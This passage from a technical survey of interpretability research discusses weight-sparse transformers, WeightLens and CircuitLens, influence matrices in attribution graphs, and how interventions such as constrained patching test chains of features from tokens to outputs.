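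Unlike these relations, the one defined earlier by intervention also includes indirect influence and any changes in attention. The virtual weight could be positive while the total effect is negative if $f_1$ also activates a third feature that strongly suppresses $f_2$.

### Models trained to have few links

Anthropic's researchers doubt that better ways of sorting virtual weights would help much, and expect finding better units to help more. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training small transformers that predict Python code to have few links from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A link is then a nonzero weight,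 and no separate dictionary is needed.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 tasks that require choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, that could still perform the task when all other nodes were fixed at their average activations. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models with the same prediction error on ordinary code.

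One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 links, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its relations can be described completely, from input tokens to output logits. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The copied value raises the logit of the matching mark.

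The main components of this circuit have only 41 links in total, so a researcher might have found it without knowing the task. This is less likely for a circuit that counts nested brackets, whose six main channels have 283 links. But the bracket circuit did lead to a successful prediction. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues expected it to fail on long lists, where the signal would be diluted. The full model and dense models of similar ability did fail in this way.

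A small circuit can perform a task without being the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found a circuit for a nonsensical task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence opening with a male name and "when" after one opening with a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes got this right more than 95 percent of the time. Some nodes also had different roles in the circuit than in the full model. Drori attributes these problems to the search for small circuits, not the sparse training, and notes that he set the other nodes to zero, which may give less faithful results than fixing them at their averages. The links are still real weights of the model, but the choice of which ones to include can be wrong.

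In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid this choice by studying one weight at a time. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 percent of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 percent. Rules that applied to more than half of all positions didn't count. In a sparse model, 9.6 percent of nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model with the same architecture. The rate was 15 percent in one of Gao and colleagues' models. Sparse training therefore makes links much easier to describe, but most still have no short description that works.

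Korznikov and colleagues restrict the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In their model, trained on children's stories, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction. A dense model needed MLPs only an eighth as wide to match its accuracy. But their method leaves the weights dense, so thousands of neurons still share 256 dimensions and their virtual weights can interfere.

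Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and they don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. Barez and colleagues report that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of a dense model at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. A similar change to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

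## Building chains from tokens to deep features

A feature in layer 20 may have no direct link to any recognizable token but have a strong link from an earlier feature that is directly linked to one. Researchers can then use the token to describe the earlier feature, and use that description to describe the later one. They can do this from the weights alone by passing token descriptions forward from layer to layer. For a single prompt, they can instead add up the influence along every path in an attribution graph.

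### Passing tokens from feature to feature

Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a method called WeightLens that works through a model's transcoder features from the earliest layer to the latest. For each feature, it takes three steps:

1. It multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings and keeps the tokens whose scores are outliers, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The decoder vector and $W_U$ give a list of output tokens in the same way.
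2. It computes the virtual weights from all features in earlier layers, keeps those that are outliers by 3 standard deviations, and adds the tokens that describe those features to the list of candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token by itself and keeps only the tokens that activate the feature.

A final program merges different forms of the same word. The method produces descriptions without a text sample or another language model.

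The threshold in the second step lets in a lot of noise. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so if virtual weights followed a normal distribution, about 22 features in each earlier layer would pass the threshold by chance. For example, one of the strongest links to a layer-21 feature that responds to insects living on plants comes from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions. The third step removes the tokens that come from such links. Without it, wrong tokens would accumulate from layer to layer.

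A layer-20 feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to forms of "all" shows what the second step adds. The tokens whose embeddings best match this feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it. A layer-18 feature whose best matches are "All", "all" and "ALL" links very strongly to the layer-20 feature, and a layer-0 feature links to the layer-18 feature.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared these links with an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all", made with the open-source library described in *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Both links between features appear in the graph, but the layer-18 feature gets 60.67 from the embedding of "all" and only 8.39 from the layer-0 feature, so the path through layer 0 hardly matters. The layer-20 feature gets 8.03 from the layer-18 feature and 8.91 directly from the embedding. Its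 main paths to the token are therefore one and two links long, although they span 20 layers. The direct contribution is compatible with the meaningless projection, because an edge in the graph includes routes through attention heads, which a projection leaves out.

### What the token check leaves out

The check in the third step compares the first item in the chain with the last, without testing the links between them. "All" activates the layer-20 feature, but it could do so entirely through the direct route, with no effect from the layer-18 feature. To test the link, a researcher would have to change the layer-18 feature while keeping "all" in the input.

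The check can also reject a link that is probably real. A layer-3 feature of Gemma responds to code that draws charts with the Python library matplotlib. A layer-2 feature for "plots" and "plotted" has a strong link to it, but neither word activates the layer-3 feature without the surrounding code. WeightLens therefore discards both words and keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature and is common in the texts that activate it most. The resulting description is correct but omits the matplotlib code that the feature mainly responds to.

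WeightLens found at least one valid input token for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2, 32.7 percent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. These figures include both directly matched and inherited tokens, so they don't show how much the chains add. In Gemma and Llama, the share drops in the middle layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that this drop may come from how the two models encode token positions, since GPT-2 uses a different method and has no such drop.

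Language model judges scored the descriptions. Clarity measures whether new texts written from the description activate the feature more than ordinary text does. Responsiveness measures whether the feature is more active on existing texts that fit the description, and purity measures whether it is active only on those. For Gemma 2 2B, the table gives the score for WeightLens first, then the score for MaxAct*, a method that summarizes activating texts.

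| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| 12 | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.65 |

WeightLens had higher clarity and lower purity in all ten layers tested. Its tokens reliably activate the features, but the features also respond to things that the tokens don't cover. Only features with a valid token can have a WeightLens score, so the table excludes the other two thirds of features. Descriptions based on activating texts are also poor for those features.

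A fourth measure, how much changing a feature affects how often the described concept appears in the model's output, was close to zero for every method in most layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since a transcoder feature represents a small part of one MLP's output and other features can compensate for a change to it.

WeightLens uses chains to find tokens, then leaves the chains out of its descriptions. It describes the layer-20 feature with only the word "all" and omits the intermediate feature in layer 18. A Ramsey-style description would include that intermediate feature. It could also include the link from "plots" to the matplotlib feature, with a clause about the context it needs.

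### Features that depend on context

The same researchers built CircuitLens for features that no single token activates. It starts with 100 texts that activate the feature to different degrees. In each text, it calculates how much every earlier position contributes to the feature through each attention head, then hides all words except the one where the feature is active and those with unusually large contributions. It can also mark which new tokens the feature helped produce when the model continues the text.

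One layer-12 feature of Gemma is active on a wide variety of nouns with no obvious theme. The words that contribute to it through attention heads show that each noun refers to something the text has already mentioned or marks as known with a word such as "the", "this" or "former". A layer-21 feature is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, and it mainly helps produce "the basis of" or "based on".

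CircuitLens then groups the texts by the features and heads that contributed to the activation. The similarity of two texts is the number of contributors they share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one text has contributors $a$, $b$ and $c$ and another has $b$, $c$ and $d$, their similarity is 2/4. Features averaged 1.05 groups in layer 0 and 4.5 in layer 7. Many features therefore have several different sets of causes. One layer-21 feature has a group of medical texts in which it helps to produce names of body parts, and another group of expressions with dashes. But some groups are too narrow. CircuitLens put white clothes and black bags in different groups for a feature that responds to colours in general.

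Finally, a language model describes each group and merges the descriptions into one. When CircuitLens used the same 2.3 billion tokens of text as MaxAct*, its descriptions had higher clarity in all ten layers (0.81 against 0.55 in layer 4, and 0.27 against 0.17 in layer 12). With about a hundredth of the text, its clarity was lower than that of MaxAct* in six layers. Adding the tokens from WeightLens removed almost all of that difference.

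CircuitLens measures contributions from the residual stream at earlier positions, so the words it leaves visible aren't strictly the endpoints of a chain. By layer 12, the residual stream at a position contains much more than the embedding of the word there. A contribution from the position of "the", for example, could be information about an earlier noun that another attention head moved there. To reach an input token, a researcher has to keep tracing back from that position.

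### Influence over all paths

An attribution graph includes all of these steps for one prompt, but a feature in it may connect to a token by thousands of paths. Ameisen and colleagues add them up with a matrix. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node:

$$A_{ji} = \frac{|A_{i\to j}|}{\sum_k |A_{k\to j}|}.$$

$A_{ji}$ is then the share of node $j$'s input that comes from node $i$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-link paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ that of all three-link paths, and so on. Their sum is the influence matrix,

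$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because an attribution graph has no loops, so the powers of $A$ are zero beyond the longest path.

This hypothetical example adds an error node to the network with "thunder", $f_1$, $f_2$ and the logit of "lightning". Feature $f_1$ gets all its input from "thunder". Feature $f_2$ gets 0.7 of its input from $f_1$ and 0.3 from the error node. The logit gets 0.6 of its input from $f_2$, 0.2 from $f_1$ and 0.2 directly from "thunder". The table shows each node's influence on the logit.

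| Links in the path | "thunder" | Error node | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All paths | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The longest path from "thunder" runs through both features and has a strength of 1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, more than the other two paths combined. The influences of "thunder" and the error node sum to 1, because they are the only nodes without inputs and all influence in the graph starts at one of them.

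The mean path length from "thunder" to the logit, with each path weighted by its strength, is

$$\frac{1(0.20) + 2(0.20) + 3(0.42)}{0.82} \approx 2.27.$$

Influence has no sign, so every number in the table would stay the same if $f_1$ directly lowered the logit of "lightning" instead of raising it. Two large contributions that cancel would also count as strong influence, even though removing both might change nothing. A description of a feature therefore needs the signed edges too.

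### Path length and the choice of dictionary

For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report a mean path length of 2.3 links in the graph built with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 in the graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer. Each dictionary had 10 million features. The researchers also compared the dictionaries on a set of ordinary texts, and they name shorter paths as one of the main advantages of the cross-layer type.

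The choice of dictionary can shorten a path, as in the graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a seven-link path consisting only of Copenhagen features. With the cross-layer transcoder, features in layer 1 that write to many later layers replace them.

The repetition probably keeps early information from fading. In many transformers, including the 18-layer one that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the residual stream grows from layer to layer. Normalization divides the stream by its size, so anything written early becomes weaker unless later layers write it again. A transcoder for one layer can represent only that layer's contribution, so each layer that repeats the information needs its own Copenhagen feature.

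The same thing could happen in the four-node network. If $f_2$ only repeated $f_1$ at greater strength, a cross-layer dictionary might replace both with one feature. If the logit then got 0.8 of its input from that feature and 0.2 from "thunder", the mean path length would drop from 2.27 to 1.8, even though the model had not changed.

We therefore can't say how far a feature is from the nearest token without naming the dictionary. The shorter description is easier to read, but it can leave out part of the computation. In the graph with separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this strengthening.

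### Broken chains and missing input

Long chains are also more likely to break. If the dictionary has no feature for one step, that step's contribution goes to an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the researcher can't trace the chain back any further. Ameisen and colleagues call this chain-breaking.

If the dictionary in the example had no feature $f_1$, the 0.7 of $f_2$'s input that came from $f_1$ would come from an error node instead, as would 0.2 of the logit's input. Only the direct path from "thunder" would be left, so the token's influence would drop from 0.82 to 0.2. Even if the remaining features were perfectly accurate, $f_2$ would no longer have any connection to an input token.

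Small errors accumulate along a chain even when no step is missing. If every node got 20 percent of its input from error nodes, a researcher could trace about 51 percent of the influence back to the start of a three-link chain ($0.8^3$) and about 21 percent for a seven-link chain ($0.8^7$).

Ameisen and colleagues measure these losses with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from token embeddings and not from error nodes, so it is 0.82 in the example. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence. With a weight of 1 for the logit, the example gives

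$$\frac{1(1) + 0.62(1) + 0.60(0.7)}{1 + 0.62 + 0.60} \approx 0.92.$$

This score is higher because it gives credit for the 70 percent of $f_2$'s input that the graph explains and counts the missing 30 percent only once.

On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", whose next word is "telephone", completeness was 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with separate transcoders. The replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. The two graphs explain their nodes' immediate inputs about equally well, but a researcher can trace far more of the output back to tokens in the cross-layer graph. The replacement score is the relevant measure for a description that has to end in tokens.

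Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organizations including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, trained both types of dictionary on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They report that cross-layer transcoders again had better replacement scores for the same number of active features, although the advantage wasn't dramatic. They also trained one set of GPT-2 transcoders further so that the model's output would change less when the transcoders replaced its MLPs. This reduced the divergence from the original output distribution from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A dictionary can therefore imitate the model's output better without making that output easier to trace. Many graphs had too many error nodes for the researchers to follow the important paths.

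Removing nodes to make a graph small enough to read lowers its scores, because each removed node counts as an error. For a prompt with an acronym, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27.

Using the model's own neurons as the nodes avoids reconstruction errors. *ADAG* (2026) builds graphs that contain only input tokens, MLP neurons and output logits, then groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. No step can be missing from the set of neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic.

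### Two-digit addition

The most complete chains come from arithmetic. To study two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=". They plotted each feature's activations in a square, with one of the two added numbers on each axis. A feature that responds to a certain sum appears as a diagonal line. One that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 appears as a regular grid of points.

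When a model adds 36 and 59, some early features represent each number exactly, while others represent its last digit or its approximate size. Other features, called lookup table features, respond to combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. These activate features for properties of the sum, such as "ends in 5" or "about 92". The last digit and the approximate size together determine the answer, 95. One chain of five links therefore runs from the token "36" to "ends in 6", "6 plus 9", "sum ends in 5", "sum ends in 95" and finally the logit of "95". There are also shorter chains, because the "6 plus 9" feature directly raises the logits of numbers that end in 5.

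The lookup table features are necessary because of how a feature adds up its inputs. Suppose a feature gets its input only from features that each respond to one of the two numbers. If $u(a)$ is the contribution of the first number, $v(b)$ that of the second and $c$ a constant, the input before the feature's threshold is

$$p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c.$$

It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4),$$

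because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" has to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, and the feature is wrongly active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A feature for a single combination does not have this problem. With $u(1) = 1$, $v(4) = 1$, all other contributions zero and $c = -1.5$, the feature's input is 0.5 for 1 + 4 and negative for every other pair. A later feature can add up several of these features, as the model's "sum ends in 5" features do. Ten combinations of last digits, from 0 + 5 to 9 + 6, give a sum ending in 5.

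This puts a lower limit on path length. A cross-layer transcoder can merge seven Copenhagen features because they repeat the same information, but it can't put a general sum feature one link away from the tokens, however many features it has. The argument assumes that attention weights and normalization don't change with the numbers, since otherwise the two contributions wouldn't simply add together.

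Within this set of prompts, each feature also has the kind of explicit definition that Ramsey couldn't find for his places on the circle. Its 10,000 activations are a complete list of what it does at the equals sign, stated in terms of the input without mentioning other features. The researchers used these lists to correct some of their labels. From ordinary texts alone, they had mistaken a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it. Both features can be active before the same answers, but only "sum ends in 5" is also active on 7 + 8. For most features of a language model, nobody can list all the relevant inputs, so similar mistakes are harder to find.

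The description still depends on the dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from other methods that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Transcoders may break this smooth arrangement into many separate lookup table features. The parallelogram constraint shows that some intermediate step has to combine the two numbers, but the model itself may not use a table for that step.

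## How far interventions confirm a chain

A chain in an attribution graph is a hypothesis about the model, because the graph describes a stand-in for it. This stand-in, the local replacement model, uses transcoder features in place of the MLPs on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues add the reconstruction errors back as constants and freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors, so the stand-in's activations and logits match the real model's exactly on that prompt. The construction guarantees this match, so it is not evidence that the two get their results in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the stand-in to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can differ from it everywhere else. Testing whether the two also agree away from that point requires changing something and comparing the effects.

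### Predicting each step

Suppose that in the network with "thunder" and "lightning", $f_1$ has an activation of 1.5 and adds 1.5 to the input of $f_2$, which gets another 0.5 from elsewhere. Each unit of $f_2$ raises the logit of "lightning" by 0.5. The graph then makes these predictions:

| Change to $f_1$ | Activation of $f_1$ | Input to $f_2$ | Activation of $f_2$ | Contribution of $f_2$ to the logit |
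|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Steering by −1 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

To confirm the chain, the researcher makes the change in the real model and measures both $f_2$ and the logit. If $f_2$ falls as predicted but the logit doesn't change, the link from $f_2$ to "lightning" is wrong, or something else compensated for the loss. If the logit falls but $f_2$ doesn't change, the intervention affected the logit by another route, which measuring the logit alone would not reveal.

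### Constrained patching

A cross-layer transcoder feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers. Subtracting its decoder vectors layer by layer during a run can count the same effect twice. The subtraction at layer 2 may already change the MLP's output at layer 3, and the subtraction at layer 3 then adds to that change.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They first run the model normally and record each MLP's output $y^\ell$. Then they choose a range of layers and compute a new output for every layer in it,

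$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,z_i\,d_i^{\ell},$$

where $d_i^{\ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $M$ is the steering factor. They hold the MLPs in the range at these values and let the later ones respond freely. A factor of 0 is ablation, and a factor of −1 reverses the feature's activation. The attention patterns stay as they were in the normal run, so the test can't detect effects that work by redirecting attention.

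This method almost always confirms the link immediately after the changed feature. If the range ends at the layer where $f_2$ reads the residual stream, the change in its input follows from the same dot product that defined the edge in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues say that this effect comes "for free" and that the real test is what happens afterwards. The drop in $f_2$ in the table is therefore almost certain, but the drop in the logit is informative because it depends on whether the real MLP responds as $f_2$ does.

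The choice of range also determines which later effects can occur. If the range covers layers 1 to 5, a feature at layer 3 still receives the change, but the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 overwrite much or all of the model's response to it. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range, so it includes these responses. However, it encodes and decodes features repeatedly, so errors can build up, and it takes the responses from the dictionary instead of the model.

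### An acronym and a sum

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place. Those letter features promote a "say DAG" feature and the "DAG" logit.

Ameisen and colleagues steered each group of word features by −1, and the matching letter features became less active. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, as the graph predicts. But steering the "say _A" group by −1 had only a minor effect on the logit, and the effect became noticeable only at a factor of −5. This group has only one feature, compared with six for "say D_", and it acts on the logit largely through "say DA_". A weak result at one steering factor therefore doesn't refute a link, though a factor of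 −5 also takes the feature very far from its normal activation.

The graph also implies a prediction about depth. The features between "Analytics" and the logit are in layer 13 and beyond, so a patching range that extends over those layers should block the chain. Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then weaken, and they attribute the weakening to this blocking. This pattern is less likely to occur by accident than a drop in the logit, because it depends on which layers the chain runs through.

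The addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku allows a sharper test because its two main paths carry different parts of the answer to 36 + 59. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features also suppressed the "6 plus 9", "sum ends in 5" and "sum ends in 95" features, but left the "about 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the path for the size of the sum but did not affect the last digit. These results would be hard to explain if the paths were not at least partly separate. In the 18-layer model, the prompt about Michael Jordan gave a similar result on a smaller scale. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group of features.

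The new answers to the sum are harder to interpret. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the digits. The graph correctly predicted which features would fall and that the answer would keep its approximate size, but not the answer itself. Suppressing features later in the chain spread the output over a range of about 5 for "6 plus 9" and a wider range for "sum ends in 95".

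All of these experiments changed groups of related features together. If a group has the expected effect, some of its members must contribute, but others may have no effect or the opposite one. The researchers also usually tried several patching ranges and kept the one with the largest effect, which for the acronym was the range that suppressed the logit most. A range chosen in advance would have given a fairer estimate of each link's strength. Ameisen and colleagues describe this validation as "very coarse" and say that ideally they would be able to predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature.

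### Ranking many effects at once

To test links without selecting them by hand, Ameisen and colleagues took 20 prompts and ablated every feature in each graph, one at a time. They measured how much the activation of each downstream feature changed relative to its original value. They compared each change with the graph's predicted influence of the ablated feature on the downstream one, summed over all paths. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings and equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs had a high predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

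This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify which features affect which others. It is weaker evidence for long chains, because many of the pairs are directly linked, and constrained patching tends to confirm direct links automatically. The patching range always started at the ablated feature's layer and ended two layers later, a choice the researchers call arbitrary. They also compared influence, which has no sign, with the absolute size of each change, so a feature that the graph shows as activating another would count as a success even if it suppressed that feature.

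A related test measured the effect of each ablation on the model's output distribution. A feature's influence over all paths predicted this effect better than its direct edge to the logit did, and the direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. The longer paths in the graph therefore contain information about the output that the direct edge does not.

*DifFRACT* (2026) runs a similar test on FLUX.1 [schnell], an image-generation model, using a separate transcoder for each layer. It compares the influence predicted by the graph with the effect of ablating single features in the original model, and reports fidelity similar to the language model result. The two tests aren't identical, so their results are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the success isn't limited to one model or to cross-layer transcoders.

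### Agreement from layer to layer

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two models as a whole, without choosing particular links. They made the same change at one token position in both, kept attention frozen, and let the change spread through the later layers. At each layer, they subtracted the activations of the normal run, leaving only what the change had caused. If $p$ is this vector in the real model and $\hat{p}$ the one in the replacement model, the usual measures of agreement are

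$$\cos(p,\hat{p}) = \frac{p\cdot\hat{p}}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert\hat{p}\rVert}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{p}-p\rVert^2}{\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$

The cosine compares only directions, while the error also depends on size.

They changed an earlier feature's activation, pushed along a feature's encoder vector, or pushed in a random direction. They consider the first the most realistic, because the model may hardly respond to a random direction, and the replacement model is most sensitive to the directions of the encoder vectors.

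One layer after the change, the cosine was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. For the dictionary with 10 million features, the cosine ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change. If $p$ and $\hat{p}$ have the same length, the error is $2 - 2\cos(p,\hat{p})$, which is 0.4 for a cosine of 0.8. The difference in direction is therefore enough to account for the error one layer after the change.

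The discrepancies grow considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues report that the accuracy of the predicted direction declines gradually, but that the accuracy of the magnitude can decline catastrophically, which they suspect is due to the frozen normalization divisors. A prediction with roughly the right direction can still be worse than predicting no effect if its magnitude is wrong. If the cosine stays at 0.8 but $\hat{p}$ becomes twice as long as $p$, the error rises to $4 + 1 - 4(0.8) = 1.8$, compared with 1 for predicting no effect. Claiming that one feature raises another several layers later is therefore safer than claiming by how much.

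Larger dictionaries didn't help. The largest had slightly worse agreement in direction and also worse errors in magnitude. Per-layer transcoders gave cosines broadly similar to those of cross-layer transcoders. They had lower error one layer after the change, but in the largest dictionaries their errors accumulated slightly faster after several layers. Overall, Ameisen and colleagues report reasonably good predictions a few layers downstream and much worse ones after many layers.

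It is tempting to extrapolate from the first layer. If every layer multiplied the cosine by 0.8, the values would be as follows:

| Layers after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, if losses multiplied | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

These numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and the losses need not multiply. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If a second error of the same size turned the vector further in the same direction, the angle would be about 74 degrees and the cosine 0.28. If it turned the vector back, the cosine would return to 1. The cosine equals the product, 0.64, when the second turn is at right angles to the first. Later layers can also amplify an error or be insensitive to it. The gradual decline that Ameisen and colleagues describe is compatible with the sequence in the table, but also with a slower one. The table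 doesn't show the growing error in magnitude, because cosine doesn't depend on length.

The residual stream may also make agreement look better than it is. A change to the stream passes on to the next layer in both models, whatever their MLPs do. Suppose a change has length 1, the real MLP adds a response of length 0.5 at right angles to it, and the replacement adds a response of the same length that has a cosine of only 0.3 with the real one. If the replacement's response is also at right angles to the original change, the total changes have a cosine of

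$$\frac{1 + 0.25(0.3)}{1.25} = 0.86.$$

The total would look faithful even though the part that the MLP computed was mostly wrong.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked at the MLP's part by itself. They computed the Jacobian of an MLP, the matrix of its output's sensitivities to its input, and measured its cosine similarity to the transcoder's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the similarity was about 0.3. Nearly all of it came from what they call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron. These features alone reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05. Results were similar in other layers.

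Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that this tests first-order effects, not large interventions. It also covers every input direction, including many that ordinary text may hardly use. The 0.3 and 0.8 results come from different models and measure different things, so one doesn't refute the other. But a chain depends on what the MLPs compute at each step, so the 0.3 result is a reason not to treat agreement in the whole residual stream as agreement about the links in the chain.

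### Layers crossed and links crossed

The decline was measured over layers, not links. A single link can cross many layers, as when the embedding of "all" directly activates a feature in layer 20, and a chain of three links may cross only three layers. Adding either links or layers could make a prediction fail, because each link depends on a real MLP responding as the dictionary's feature does, and the model can react to the change at any layer, even if the graph shows no feature there.

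Constrained patching makes it especially easy to confuse the number of links in a chain with the number of layers whose MLPs can react to the change. Suppose a feature in layer 1 links directly to one in layer 15. If the patching range covers all the layers in between, the MLPs there can't react, and the test will confirm the link. If the range ends at layer 3, about eleven layers of MLPs can react before the change reaches its target. The same single link could therefore pass one test and fail the other.

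To separate the effects of distance in layers and distance in links, a researcher could compare pairs of features that are the same number of layers apart, some connected mainly by one link and others mainly by three. A second comparison could fix the number of links and vary the number of layers. The data from ablating every feature on 20 prompts would be a good place to start, because the powers of $A$, the matrix of input shares, give the strength of paths of each length. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the number of links in this way, so it is unknown whether a chain of four links is less reliable than a chain of two that spans the same layers.

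Replications on open models have mainly tested whether circuit tracing finds sensible mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues report work by several groups on Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-2, some of it with the circuit-tracer library. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Gemma activates features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". But the graph also contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features could therefore lower the logit of "Austin" even if the path through Texas had no effect, so a test of that path must also change the Texas features.

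In Llama-3.2-1B, some features track where a clause ends. They affect how the model parses "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence. This confirms that the features affect the output, but it doesn't show how many steps the effect takes.

In another successful intervention, Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of transcoder features that match a known set of 28 neurons for addition in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's accuracy fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. This is strong evidence that one layer helps produce the answer, but the experiment didn't test a chain of features.

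Another approach is to trace a mechanism that researchers already understand from other methods. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder and found features that respond to larger numbers, but these didn't always behave like the neurons. The feature with the strongest link to the logit of "18" promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790. This mismatch doesn't prove the chain wrong. The comparison used only each feature's direct contribution to the logits, and Goodfire notes that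 features may act differently in combination.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one case study using the model's own neurons instead of a dictionary, and reports results analogous to those from a cross-layer transcoder. If the broad outline of a mechanism appears with both kinds of units, it is less likely to be an artifact of the dictionary. This reasoning doesn't apply to the individual links, because the two methods have different nodes.

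### The effect of the ablation method

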